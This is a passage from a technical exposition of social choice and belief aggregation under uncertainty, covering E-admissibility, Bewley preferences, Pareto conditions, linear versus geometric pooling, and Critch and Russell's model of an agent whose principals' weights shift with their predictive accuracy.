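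The doctors can distinguish the two cases by using a better-chosen set. Suppose it contains every probability distribution in which the allergy and the weather event are independent, the allergy has a probability from 40% to 60%, and the weather event has a probability from 20% to 80%. The weather plan is then never best, because the weather carries no information about the allergy and finding out about it lowers utility by 0.01. A treatment that was sure to be worth 0.55 would still be E-admissible, since it beats both drugs when the chance of the allergy is 50%. This set is not convex, and Seidenfeld counts the freedom to use such sets as an advantage of his approach.

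Maximality is the most permissive of these rules. It would allow the phased withdrawal even if that option scored only 0.4 for both George and Tony, although a coin toss between the extremes would be better for each of them. Levi and his critics all reject maximality for this reason, and they agree on E-admissibility though they disagree about the set.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, raises a difficulty for any approach that ranks gambles by a set of expected utilities. Suppose the council could turn the quarry into a car park, worth 0.4 to both Mara and Tomas. Both prefer a coin toss between the lake and the cliffs, which is worth 0.5 to each, so the group does too. But Mara prefers the car park to the cliffs, and Tomas prefers it to the lake. The group therefore prefers the toss to the car park, but whichever way the coin lands, it does not prefer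 the result to the car park. Lederman develops an alternative that forbids this pattern but gives up the standard *independence axiom*, which holds that a preference between two options survives when each is mixed in the same way with a third.

### What breaks the ties

When several options are permissible, something other than the set has to decide between them. In a heart-surgery trial that Seidenfeld describes, the tie-breaker was the value of information. Five experts gave their opinions on how two blood-pressure drugs would affect 16 types of patient. For each new patient, the researchers updated all five opinions on the results so far. The patient received the better drug if the experts agreed on one, and otherwise whichever drug would give the more informative result. By the experts' own judgment, their disagreement harmed no patient, since at least one of them thought the assigned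 drug was best, and it helped settle the question for later patients. The experts shared a goal, however, and more data would not have settled a disagreement about what to aim for.

Levi breaks ties by security, which means comparing the worst that could happen under each option. He does this only where expected utility doesn't settle the choice, and he uses it to explain a puzzle from Maurice Allais. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. No single utility function yields both choices. Levi suggests that these people have not decided how much better $5 million is than $1 million, so they compare worst cases and take the certain million in the first choice. In the second, both gambles might pay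 nothing, so they compare the next-worst outcomes and choose the chance of $5 million.

Mara and Tomas both prefer to leave the quarry open, but Levi's larger set includes their averages, under which levelling is better, so both options are E-admissible. The playing field is worth 0.6 whatever the winter, while the open quarry could turn out to be worth 0.5 or less under every utility in the set. The town would therefore choose the playing field on grounds of security, again overruling both residents. If the set contained only the residents' own two pairs, levelling would not be permissible.

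The smaller set also settles more comparisons. It ranks plan A above plan B as soon as Dana and Eli both prefer A, while Levi's set gives no ranking until the extra chance of a hospital exceeds 3 points. But neither set ranks two options when Dana and Eli disagree about them, and disagreements become more common as a group grows. In a town of ten thousand, one unusual resident can block a ranking that everyone else accepts. Levi's set for the town would contain 100 million combinations of one resident's belief with one resident's utility, before any averaging.

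The members may be undecided too. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that the usual Pareto principle doesn't cover agreements that involve indecision. They propose a version that applies even when some people reserve judgment. Under it, for every combination of the members' utility functions, society has a utility function that is a weighted sum of them.

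E-admissibility always permits each member's favourite option, so whoever chooses among the permissible options has great power. If Dana always made that choice, she would get her favourite every time, and the board would behave exactly as if it had adopted her probability and utility.

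## When people's own beliefs are imprecise

In the examples so far, only groups have had belief sets. Mara, Dana and the others each gave every state a single probability, but most people can't honestly be that precise. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos et al., 2016) gives the example of France and Britain evaluating a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it at between 40% and 60%. Neither can narrow its range, because scientists don't know exactly how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases and nobody can predict future technology well.

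Imprecise beliefs can make compromise easier. When two people have different tastes and different single forecasts, their preferences can't be combined in a way that satisfies the Pareto condition without making one of them a dictator. This is sometimes possible when each person has a range of forecasts and the ranges overlap.

### Preferences that hold under every forecast

Danan and colleagues describe such governments with a model by the economist Truman Bewley. A person with a *Bewley preference* has a utility function u and a belief set P, which contains every probability distribution that the person finds plausible. P is convex, so it also contains every average of its members. The person considers act f at least as good as act g exactly when

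EU(f, p) ≥ EU(g, p) for every p in P,

where EU(f, p) is the expected utility of f under u and p. If P contains only one distribution, this is ordinary subjective expected utility. If it contains several, and they disagree about which act is better, the person has no preference between the two. The person can still rank all outcomes that are certain, because no forecast affects them.

Suppose a sea wall would cost 18 and would save 50 if the world warmed by 4°C, in utility units that both governments share. If the probability of that warming is p, the wall's expected value is 50p − 18. Britain puts p between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the wall worth between 2 and 12, so Britain wants it built. France puts p between 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a range of −13 to 7, so France can't say whether building the wall is better than doing nothing. France may still have to vote, and a learner that recorded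 only votes would treat France's guess as a definite preference.

The learner could find the French range by offering lotteries. France definitely prefers a bet that wins a prize if the world warms by 4°C to a lottery with a 9% chance of the same prize. It definitely prefers a lottery with a 51% chance to the bet. For chances between 10% and 50%, it can't decide. In this model, a full set of such preferences uniquely determines the belief set if utility does not depend on the state.

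### Using only the forecasts that everyone accepts

Danan and colleagues require the group to consider f at least as good as g whenever every member does. They assume that the group has a Bewley preference too. They also assume diverse tastes in Mongin's sense, so that for each member there are two outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The group then meets the requirement exactly when

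u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and P₀ lies inside Pᵢ for every member i with θᵢ > 0.

Here u₀ and P₀ belong to the group and γ is a constant. The weights θᵢ are nonnegative, and at least one is positive.

The group may therefore use only distributions that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. If both governments have positive weight, the European Commission may use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. The wall is then worth between 2 and 7, so the Commission builds it, even though France could not decide whether to. Because its set of beliefs is smaller, the group leaves fewer choices undecided than its members do.

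If the members' ranges have nothing in common, somebody must get a weight of zero. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, disagree about whether state A or state B will occur. (This Ann is not the one who shared a project with Ben.) Ann gives state A a 60% to 80% chance, while Bob gives it 20% to 30%.

To see why they can't both count, suppose that only Ann cares about a new road in her district. She definitely prefers getting the road if state A occurs over a lottery with a 59% chance of the road. Bob is indifferent, so the group must consider the first option at least as good. If Ann has a positive weight, the group values the road, so every probability of A in its belief set must be at least 59%. The same argument with other lotteries shows that the set must lie between 60% and 80%. Likewise, if Bob has a positive weight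 and there is something only he cares about, the set must lie between 20% and 30%. No probability satisfies both requirements, so the group has to ignore either Ann or Bob. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves the general case in much the same way.

The theorem does not determine which of them the group ignores. Suppose a third politician, Carla, puts the chance of state A between 25% and 65%. The group can't count all three politicians, but it can count Ann and Carla, using probabilities from 60% to 65%, or Bob and Carla, using 25% to 30%.

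The argument about the road does not rely on spurious unanimity, because Bob has no stake in the road and so has no opposing taste to cancel out. Nakamura shows that the same restriction follows from two modest conditions. The group must respect unanimity about outcomes that are certain, and it must follow each person's preferences on matters that affect only that person, such as the colour of their shirt. The difficulty is that the group has to use the same belief set for both Ann's private matters and Bob's.

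Overlapping ranges also prevent agreements like the duel. If everyone finds some distribution plausible, they would all keep any preference they all definitely hold if they adopted that distribution. Danan and colleagues point out that their condition then coincides with a version of the no-betting condition.

Danan and colleagues expect overlap when people have different but consistent pieces of evidence, or when they start from the same model and don't fully trust it. In the first case, the intersection can even combine the evidence. In Pivato and Tchouante's search for the lost hiker, each searcher could have considered every distribution that their tip allowed. The only distribution common to both sets would have correctly put the hiker in the centre of the park.

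However, the intersection rule gives great power to people with precise beliefs. If Britain settled on exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45% too, as long as Britain had any weight. France could pull the Commission's range down to between 40% and 41% by claiming that its own range ended at 41%. The rule therefore rewards members for claiming more precision than they have. If every member has a different single forecast, one member determines both the group's belief and its utility, even though the group was free to use a belief set. Dana and Eli's health board avoided this only by keeping a separate utility function with each belief.

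### Cautious people

The theorem would fail if it had to cover every preference that people express. Many people make a definite choice even when their forecasts conflict, for example by comparing the worst expected utility of each act. Suppose that Ann and Bob now share a range of 20% to 80% for state A and both choose this way. One act gives Ann a utility of 1 in state A and Bob a utility of 1 in state B, and 0 otherwise. Its worst expected utility is 0.2 for each of them, so both prefer an alternative that gives each of them 0.25 for certain. But the act has an average utility of 0.5 in either state, so a group with equal weights prefers it to the alternative.

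In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008) found that such impossibilities arise in a wide variety of models in which people have ranges of probabilities, even under a restricted Pareto condition. Danan and colleagues respond by asking the group to respect only the part of each person's preferences that doesn't depend on their attitude to uncertainty. A preference belongs to this part if it survives mixing both acts in the same way with any third act. Ann's preference for 0.25 doesn't belong, because the act's value ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across her forecasts. The group may therefore overrule her and Bob.

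### When almost agreeing is not enough

A belief set treats every distribution as either plausible or not. Nakamura considers people who find some distributions more plausible than others. Such a person considers f at least as good as g when

EU(f, p) + c(p) ≥ EU(g, p) for every distribution p.

The number c(p) is how far f may fall short of g under p without ruling out a preference for f. It is zero for the distributions the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. A Bewley preference is the special case in which c is zero inside the belief set and infinite outside it.

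Nakamura proves that if tastes are diverse and the group respects unanimity, the group's utility is again a weighted sum, and its allowance c₀ satisfies

c₀(p) ≥ θᵢ × cᵢ(p) for every member i and every distribution p.

The group's allowance must be zero for some distribution, since otherwise the group would consider an outcome at least as good as one that is certain to be slightly better. At that distribution, θᵢ × cᵢ(p) must be zero for every member, so everyone with a positive weight must find that distribution most plausible.

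Suppose Mara's best guess for the chance of a wet winter is 50% and Tomas's is 51%. Their allowances are 10 × (p − 0.50)² and 10 × (p − 0.51)². They consider nearly the same forecasts plausible to nearly the same degree, but no forecast has an allowance of zero for both, so the town has to ignore either Mara or Tomas. If they had Bewley preferences with ranges of 40% to 60% and 41% to 61%, the town could count both. So the possibility result for belief sets depends on the assumption that people find every forecast in their range equally plausible.

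A larger group can give weight to several members at once only if they all share at least one most plausible distribution. If a third resident with different tastes shared Mara's best guess of 50%, the town could give weight to both of them and ignore Tomas, or give weight to Tomas alone. The group must follow a single person only when no two members share a best guess.

The disagreement between Mara and Tomas does little practical harm, though. The town could give them equal weights, average their allowances and subtract 0.00025 so that the lowest value is zero. This would violate unanimity by at most 0.00025, on a scale where the lake and the cliffs differ by 1 for each of them. As with Nascimento's limits on errors, a designer who accepts tiny violations can still give weight to both people.

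A bigger worry is that such preferences need not be transitive. Someone may consider f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, without considering f at least as good as h, because the shortfalls add up. Nakamura considers it controversial whether a society should have such preferences. If the group's preferences must be transitive, it has to use an ordinary belief set, which can contain only distributions that every member with a positive weight finds most plausible.

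### Respecting shared indecision

People may abstain in an election because they doubt that either option is better, and a group could try to respect that doubt too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proposes a condition called *Pareto\**, under which the group must not consider option f at least as good as option g if no member does. When members have precise beliefs, this is almost the same as weak Pareto, because anyone who does not consider f at least as good as g strictly prefers g. When beliefs are imprecise, the condition also covers members who reserve judgment.

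Ann and Bob again share a range of 20% to 80% for state A. They are considering a reform, and the status quo is worth 0 to each.

| | State A | State B | Expected utility of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | −50 to 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | −50 to 10 |
| Average | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Ann and Bob each have some forecast under which the reform is worth 10 to them, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under Pareto\*, the group must not consider the status quo at least as good either. But a group that averages their utilities loses 20 from the reform whatever it believes, so it prefers the status quo. Unequal weights do not solve the problem. If Ann had three times Bob's weight, the same conflict would arise over a reform that tripled Bob's gains and losses.

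With diverse tastes, a group can satisfy Pareto\* in only two ways:

- Everyone with a positive weight has the same single probability distribution, and the group's belief set includes it.
- Only one member has a positive weight, and the group's belief set includes that member's whole set.

Ann and Bob agree completely about what is plausible, but because they share a range of probabilities rather than a single forecast, one of them must be a utility dictator. A much narrower range would not prevent this. If both put the chance of state A between 49% and 51%, a reform with gains of 100 and losses of 103 would produce the same conflict. The dictator determines only the group's tastes, since the group may add anyone else's forecasts to its belief set. But if the group must also satisfy the usual Pareto condition, its belief set must equal the dictator's.

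This seems a better reason to reject Pareto\* than to give up sharing influence. Ann hesitates because the chance of state A might be 80%, and Bob because it might be 20%, so their shared indecision is spurious in the same way as the agreement to duel. The reform is certain to hurt one of them more than it helps the other.

### Limiting unanimity to common tastes

One can avoid these dictators by applying unanimity only to *common-taste acts*. Two acts are common-taste if everyone has the same utilities for all their possible outcomes, up to scale and zero point. In the simplest case, which Pivato and Tchouante use for beliefs, each act yields either a good outcome or a bad one, and everyone agrees which is which.

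Danan and colleagues prove that a group respects unanimity about such acts exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its belief set lies inside the convex hull of all their belief sets. They assume only that everyone strictly ranks some pair of outcomes the same way. If Ann puts the probability of state A at 60% to 80% and Bob puts it at 20% to 30%, the group may use any probabilities from 20% to 80%. It can't go higher, because both of them prefer a lottery with an 81% chance of the good outcome to getting that outcome only if state A occurs.

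Ann and Bob can now both have positive weights, but the condition protects them much less. The group may still reject the project that Ann and Ben both want in the other example, because their tastes differ. In Ann and Bob's case, the group may also adopt a belief of exactly 80%, Ann's highest figure, and ignore Bob's forecasts.

A common-taste version of Pareto\* limits this freedom. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B. It is worth between −10 and 10 to Ann and between −50 and −40 to Bob, so neither considers it at least as good as the status quo. A group that gave state A a probability of exactly 80% would value the reform at 10 and adopt it, which the common-taste version forbids.

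To satisfy the condition, the group must account for every way of choosing one plausible distribution from each member. For each choice, the group's belief set must contain some weighted average of the chosen distributions, with no negative weights. If we choose 60% for Ann and 30% for Bob, the group needs a probability between 30% and 60%. Any such probability also works for every other choice, because Ann's figure is never below 60% and Bob's is never above 30%. The group then has a forecast under which the reform loses at least 10, so it no longer considers the reform at least as good as the status quo.

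The group could even meet this condition with a single probability of 45%, which neither Ann nor Bob finds plausible. The condition is stricter when ranges overlap. Both governments might choose any probability from 40% to 50%, so the Commission's set must include that whole interval. The full Pareto condition keeps the set inside the same interval if both governments count, so the two conditions together determine the set exactly. With three or more states of the world, the two conditions can conflict, because every average of one member's distribution and another's may lie outside the overlap.

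If all members have the same belief set, the two common-taste conditions together require the group to have that set too. Danan and colleagues' condition alone would let the group discard most of it.

The restriction to identical tastes can be loosened. The two theorems still hold if the conditions cover every agreement that would remain even if members swapped beliefs. For the usual Pareto condition, this is Levi's test of robust unanimity. So the group can also respect agreements between people whose tastes differ a little.

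However, the repair does not work for Nakamura's graded beliefs. The allowance c(p) is in units of utility, so doubling someone's utilities also doubles their allowances. One therefore can't combine the allowances without first choosing a scale for people's utilities. Nakamura leaves open whether another weakening of Pareto would work.

Common-taste conditions allow many ways to combine beliefs, and one way to choose among them is to set explicit weights. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, study experts who adopt the decision maker's utility function but have their own belief sets. Everyone judges an act by its lowest expected utility. A natural Pareto condition then holds exactly when the decision maker's belief set contains every average of the experts' beliefs produced by some set of weightings. If Ann and Bob were the experts, equal weights alone would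 give a range of 40% to 55%, while allowing every possible weighting would give the full 20% to 80%.

### From a range to a decision

A group with a wide belief set often can't rank its options, but it still has to choose. If the Commission used the whole hull of the French and British ranges, from 10% to 60%, the sea wall would be worth between −13 and 12. Danan and colleagues show that practically any consistent way of completing the group's ranking scores each act by

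V(f) = α(f) × lowest expected utility + (1 − α(f)) × highest expected utility,

where α(f) is a degree of caution between 0 and 1. The Commission would build the wall if its caution were below 0.48. But caution can vary from one act to another, and with the right choices of α(f) the formula even reproduces expected utility with a single belief. It therefore guides a designer only once the designer has fixed α(f) on other grounds.

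In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) consider a fully cautious society, with α(f) = 1 for every act. Its members have precise beliefs, so all its uncertainty comes from their disagreement. Alon and Gayer show that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when the society's utility is a weighted average of the members' utilities and its belief set contains only weighted averages of their probabilities. They also cover the case where the society may not rule out any member's belief.

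Caution can change a decision about the quarry. Of the two swimmers, Mara puts the chance of a wet winter at 70% and Ines puts it at 40%, so a society that uses an equal linear pool of their beliefs values leaving the quarry open at 0.55. A cautious society that includes both beliefs values it at 0.4. If the playing field were worth 0.5 to each swimmer, the first society would leave the quarry open and the cautious one would level it.

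Making the planner more cautious can also bring back a dictator. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who fears that all the members' beliefs are somewhat wrong. The planner scores each policy pessimistically and also considers distributions outside the belief set, penalizing them more the further they are from it. The planner may use any part of the convex hull of the members' beliefs as the belief set, but always picks just one member's belief.

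Adding beliefs to a set can lower a pessimistic score but never raise it, so a planner who wants the highest score uses a single belief. Under Mudekereza's penalty, averaging two beliefs doesn't help either, because the average never scores higher than the better of the two. This result depends on letting the planner choose beliefs according to how much welfare they predict, which looks like wishful thinking. A designer could avoid this by choosing the belief set based on evidence.

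Mudekereza recovers a compromise by returning to the intersection rule. Suppose each member has a reference distribution and finds everything within a certain distance of it plausible. If the members' sets just touch, they share only one distribution, and the planner must use it. For example, if Ann's range is 70% plus or minus 10 points and Bob's is 30% plus or minus 30 points, they share only 60%. This is an average of 70% and 30% that gives Ann three times Bob's weight, because her range is a third as wide. Again, the more confident person gets more influence, whether or not the confidence is justified.

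### People who are unsure what they want

People can be undecided about their values as well as their forecasts. Kurata and Nakamura apply Pareto\* to lotteries with known odds, where each person has a set of utility functions instead of a set of probabilities. Suppose Tomas still values the playing field at 0.6, but Mara is unsure whether it is worth 0.4 or 0.7. A coin toss between the lake and the cliffs is worth 0.5 to each of them. Tomas prefers the field and Mara can't decide, so neither considers the toss at least as good as the field. If the town gave Mara 80% of the weight and used only her lower figure, it would value the field at 0.44 and choose the toss. This violates Pareto\*, so the town must also keep a utility function based on her higher figure.

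There is no dictator here, unlike in the case of Ann and Bob. The group may have many utility functions and may weight its members differently in each, whereas Ann and Bob's group had to fit every forecast with one utility function. Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker condition, which only requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group doesn't consider the second at least as good as the first. Under some technical assumptions, this condition holds exactly when at least one of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

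McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, allow even more unusual preferences. In their example, a person can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, though she prefers two units of either to one of the other. She cares about money only to break ties. No single number can represent how good a bundle of these goods is for her, so they use a list of three numbers and a rule for comparing lists.

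People's values can still be added up when they can't compare some options. One theorem assumes that everyone's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, and that the group satisfies the usual Pareto conditions and a condition for indecision. In its simplest form, the indecision condition means that if one member can't compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the group can't compare them either. Under these assumptions, the ranking of a finite group is a sum of representations of its members' rankings. A version of the theorem also covers infinite populations, which matter if a group includes all future generations.

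McCarthy and colleagues warn that subjective uncertainty is likely to bring the impossibility results back. Their sum need not split into a belief set and a utility function, just as the sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities did not split into a probability and a utility. If a designer insists on the split, the condition for indecision becomes very demanding. Ann, whose range for state A is 60% to 80%, can't decide between getting her road if A occurs and a lottery with a 70% chance of it. Bob is indifferent, so the group must be undecided. The same holds for every chance between 60% and 80%, so the group's range must include all of Ann's. The Pareto condition also keeps the group's range inside Ann's, so the two must be identical. The same argument applies to Bob, so both can count only if their ranges are the same.

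## How the combination should respond to evidence

A group's belief should change with new evidence, as its members' beliefs do. Suppose everyone learns the same fact. The group could pool its members' beliefs and then update the pool, or the members could update first and the group could pool the results. With a linear pool, the two orders usually give different answers.

One fix is to multiply people's probabilities instead of adding them. It then makes no difference whether the probabilities are combined before or after updating on the evidence, but the group still overrules some unanimous choices. Another fix is to let each person's influence grow or shrink with the accuracy of their predictions, which respects unanimity but can leave one person in control.

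### Pooling before or after the news

In Seidenfeld's example, one doctor puts a patient's chance of an allergy at 40% and the chance of an unrelated weather event in China at 20%, while a second doctor puts them at 60% and 80%. If the event happens, neither doctor changes their mind about the patient, so an equal linear pool of their updated beliefs still puts the allergy at 50%. If they pool first and update afterwards, the result is 56%.

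| | Allergy and weather event | Weather event | Allergy, given the weather event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second doctor | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Chinese weather counts as medical evidence in the pool, although both doctors think it irrelevant. This is why pooling favoured the plan of choosing a drug by the weather. That plan scored 0.55, which is 0.56 minus a small deduction for finding out the weather.

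Dividing 0.28 by 0.50 gives the same result as averaging 40% and 60% with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The second doctor gave the event a higher probability, so Bayes' rule shifts weight towards that doctor's opinions on everything, including the allergy. That shift would make sense if good weather forecasters tended to be good diagnosticians, but nothing in the example suggests that they do.

A group that pools again after each piece of news can also lose money for certain. Before the news, the doctors' pool implies that 56 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the patient has the allergy, with a refund if the weather event doesn't happen. The fair price is 44 cents if the refund instead applies when the event does happen. A bookmaker sells the group the first bet and buys the second from it. After learning whether the event happened, the group pools again and values the bet that wasn't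 refunded at 50 cents in either case. The bookmaker reverses that bet at the new price and gains 6 cents.

The group can avoid this by pooling once, at the start, and updating that single belief from then on. But it then has to remember how well each doctor predicted past events, because their current beliefs don't contain enough information to set the right weights. If the doctors had swapped weather forecasts, they would still give the allergy 40% and 60% after the event, but the group would have to give it 44% instead of 56%.

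### Multiplying instead of adding

For each state, a geometric pool raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For two people with equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities before rescaling. The doctors' geometric pool gives 25% to each of the four combinations of allergy and weather, so the probability of the allergy stays at 50% whatever the weather in China.

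A geometric pool gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling. When people learn that an event has happened, each person drops the states outside it and multiplies their probabilities for the remaining states by a constant. In the pool, these constants combine into one common factor, which disappears when the pool is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one.

However, a geometric pool can depart from a probability on which everyone agrees.

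| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Second person | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Equal linear pool | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal geometric pool | 32.2% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

Geometric pooling lowers the probability of states on which people disagree, which raises the probability of state 1. Both people would rather have a 31% chance of a prize than win it if state 1 occurs, but the group would rather bet on state 1. This violates the restricted Pareto condition, which led to linear pools.

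The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the world. If states 2 and 3 become a single state, "not state 1", both people give it 70%, and the geometric pool puts state 1 back at 30%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, acknowledges that linear pools don't have this problem, but doubts that the advantage survives in practice. A finer description often makes people aware of possibilities they had overlooked, and they may then revise their other probabilities.

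Dietrich also gives a reason why the group need not adopt every probability its members share. Suppose everyone in a group believes that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe that the government's advisers predicted harm and were right. Others believe that the advisers denied any harm and were wrong. The group agrees about the economy only because its members hold opposite beliefs about the advisers. Dietrich calls such agreement indirectly spurious, and asks the group to respect unanimity only when its members share all their beliefs, including the underlying ones.

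### What consistent updating requires

Dietrich looks for every rule that makes a group rational both at a single moment and over time. The conditions are:

- The members and the group follow expected utility, and an act may yield a lottery in each state.
- When everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- If all members have the same beliefs and all are indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
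- The group's preferences depend continuously on those of its members.

The members' utilities stay fixed, but the rule must work for any beliefs they might have, as long as there is at least one state that nobody rules out. For any finite number of states except two, the conditions hold exactly when

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, and p₀(s) = c × p₁(s)^β₁ × … × pₙ(s)^βₙ.

The group therefore combines utilities linearly, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and beliefs geometrically. The powers β are the belief weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is the rescaling factor. The utility weights could be zero or negative, although a stronger Pareto condition makes them positive.

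The argument for the geometric pool starts with the odds between two states, s and t. If everyone learns that one of them is the true state, each person's belief reduces to their odds of s against t. The news must leave the group's own odds unchanged, so these can depend only on the members' odds. For any third state r, a person's odds of s against r equal their odds of s against t times their odds of t against r, and the same must be true of the group. Multiplying each member's two odds and then pooling must therefore give the same result as pooling first and then multiplying. The only continuous rule that does this raises each member's odds to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The powers must add up to 1 so that when all members hold identical beliefs, the group holds them too.

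The argument requires at least three states. With only two, a linear pool also passes the test, because any evidence that rules out a state leaves only one.

Dietrich illustrates the theorem with a variant of the duel. The first man still values winning at 1 and losing at −5, but the second is reckless and values them at 1 and 0. Calling the duel off is worth 0 to both. The first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The last two columns give the value of the duel before and after everyone learns that the second man does not have a better weapon.

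| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has better weapon | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 12% | 37% | −0.74 | 0.01 |

The group would plan to allow the duel if there turned out to be no better weapon, because its original linear pool, updated on that news, gives the duel a value of 0.08. But when the news arrives and the group pools the men's updated beliefs instead, it values the duel at −0.19 and forbids it. A group that uses the geometric pool carries out its plan.

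Before the news, though, both groups reject a duel that both men want, so consistent updating does not make a group respect unanimity. With equal weights, the group would also reject Ann and Ben's project.

The theorem also covers news that reaches only one member, provided every member has a positive belief weight. The group then updates as if everyone had heard the news. This helps when one searcher has a tip about a lost hiker, but it also means that if any member mistakenly rules out the true state, the group does too, and no later evidence can reverse this.

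Dietrich conjectures that adding the restricted Pareto condition to his list, to keep the advantages of both pools, would leave only rules with a probability dictator. The group's belief would have to be both a linear pool and a geometric pool, and the two coincide for all beliefs only if one person has all the weight.

### Weights that follow the evidence

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up separate aggregation. It considers an agent, such as an AI system, that acts for several *principals*. The principals may be people, companies or states, and they have different beliefs and utilities. Before the agent starts work, the principals choose its *policy*, which specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations. They want the policy to be Pareto-optimal. In a podcast interview with Andrew Critch, Filan (2020)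 explains that, for two people, this means there is no other agent they would both prefer to use.

In their main example, Alice and Bob (not the earlier pair) own a robot that will soon divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

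| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights cannot carry it out. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30 × (1 − r). The robot splits the cake when r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour. At r = 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it to Alice, so the robot could give her all of a red cake and half of a green one, but Bob would then expect only 18. Every fixed weight leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

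To find all the Pareto-optimal policies, Critch and Russell apply the geometry of Harsanyi's theorem to policies, which the agent may choose between at random. A policy on the edge of the achievable set, where nobody can gain without a loss to someone else, maximises

w₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × EU₂

for some weights that are not negative. This is the ex ante score, applied to whole policies instead of single acts.

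Their *mixture lemma* reinterprets the sum using an imaginary coin, tossed before the robot starts, that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the right one to maximise. If it lands tails, the same holds for Bob. The Pareto-optimal policies are the ones that would be best for a single agent who knew all this but hadn't seen the coin. After every observation, this agent would use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about how the coin landed.

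The main theorem follows directly. At each step, the robot must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × L₁ × EU₁(action) + w₂ × L₂ × EU₂(action).

L₁ is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, taking the robot's own actions as given. EU₁ is her expected utility, according to her own beliefs, after those observations. The robot therefore behaves as if Alice's weight were

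w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂).

When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, L₁ always equals L₂, so the weights never change. That is Harsanyi's case.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. The robot splits the cake unless somebody's updated weight exceeds two thirds, the point at which 30 times the weight equals 20. If Alice thought a red cake 60% likely and Bob thought it 40% likely, the winner's weight would be only 0.6 and the robot would split a cake of either colour. Both would prefer the split, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

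At the quarry, this method gives Mara and Tomas the result they could not get from separate averages. Suppose a machine can wait until spring and then provide the lake, the cliffs or the playing field. With fixed equal weights, it chooses the playing field whether the winter is wet or dry. With shifting weights, a wet winter raises the weight of Mara, who gave it a 70% probability, and lowers the weight of Tomas, who gave it 20%. Her weight becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78%, so she gets her lake. After a dry winter, Tomas has 73% of the weight and gets his cliffs. Leaving the quarry open, which both of them wanted, has the same results.

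The machine can respect unanimity because it no longer has a separate belief and a state-independent utility. For Ann and Ben, the likelihoods produce the same 9-to-1 weights as when their group had state-dependent utilities. Here the weights are the terms of a bet between Ann and Ben about the evidence, whereas earlier they looked like a side effect of rewriting the sum.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, also reads the hidden coin as tying facts to values, so that learning how the world works seems to reveal which utility one ought to maximise. Critch suggests that a person who behaved like this might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions. But the coin is fictional, and Alice's success in predicting a colour is no reason to think that she deserves cake.

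### Drift towards one person

Small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and that Alice gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance while Bob gives each a 40% chance. Every event that happens multiplies the odds between their weights by 1.5 in Alice's favour. Two events are enough to take Alice past the two-thirds threshold and win her the cake. If all ten happen, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which puts the weights at about 98% for Alice and 2% for Bob.

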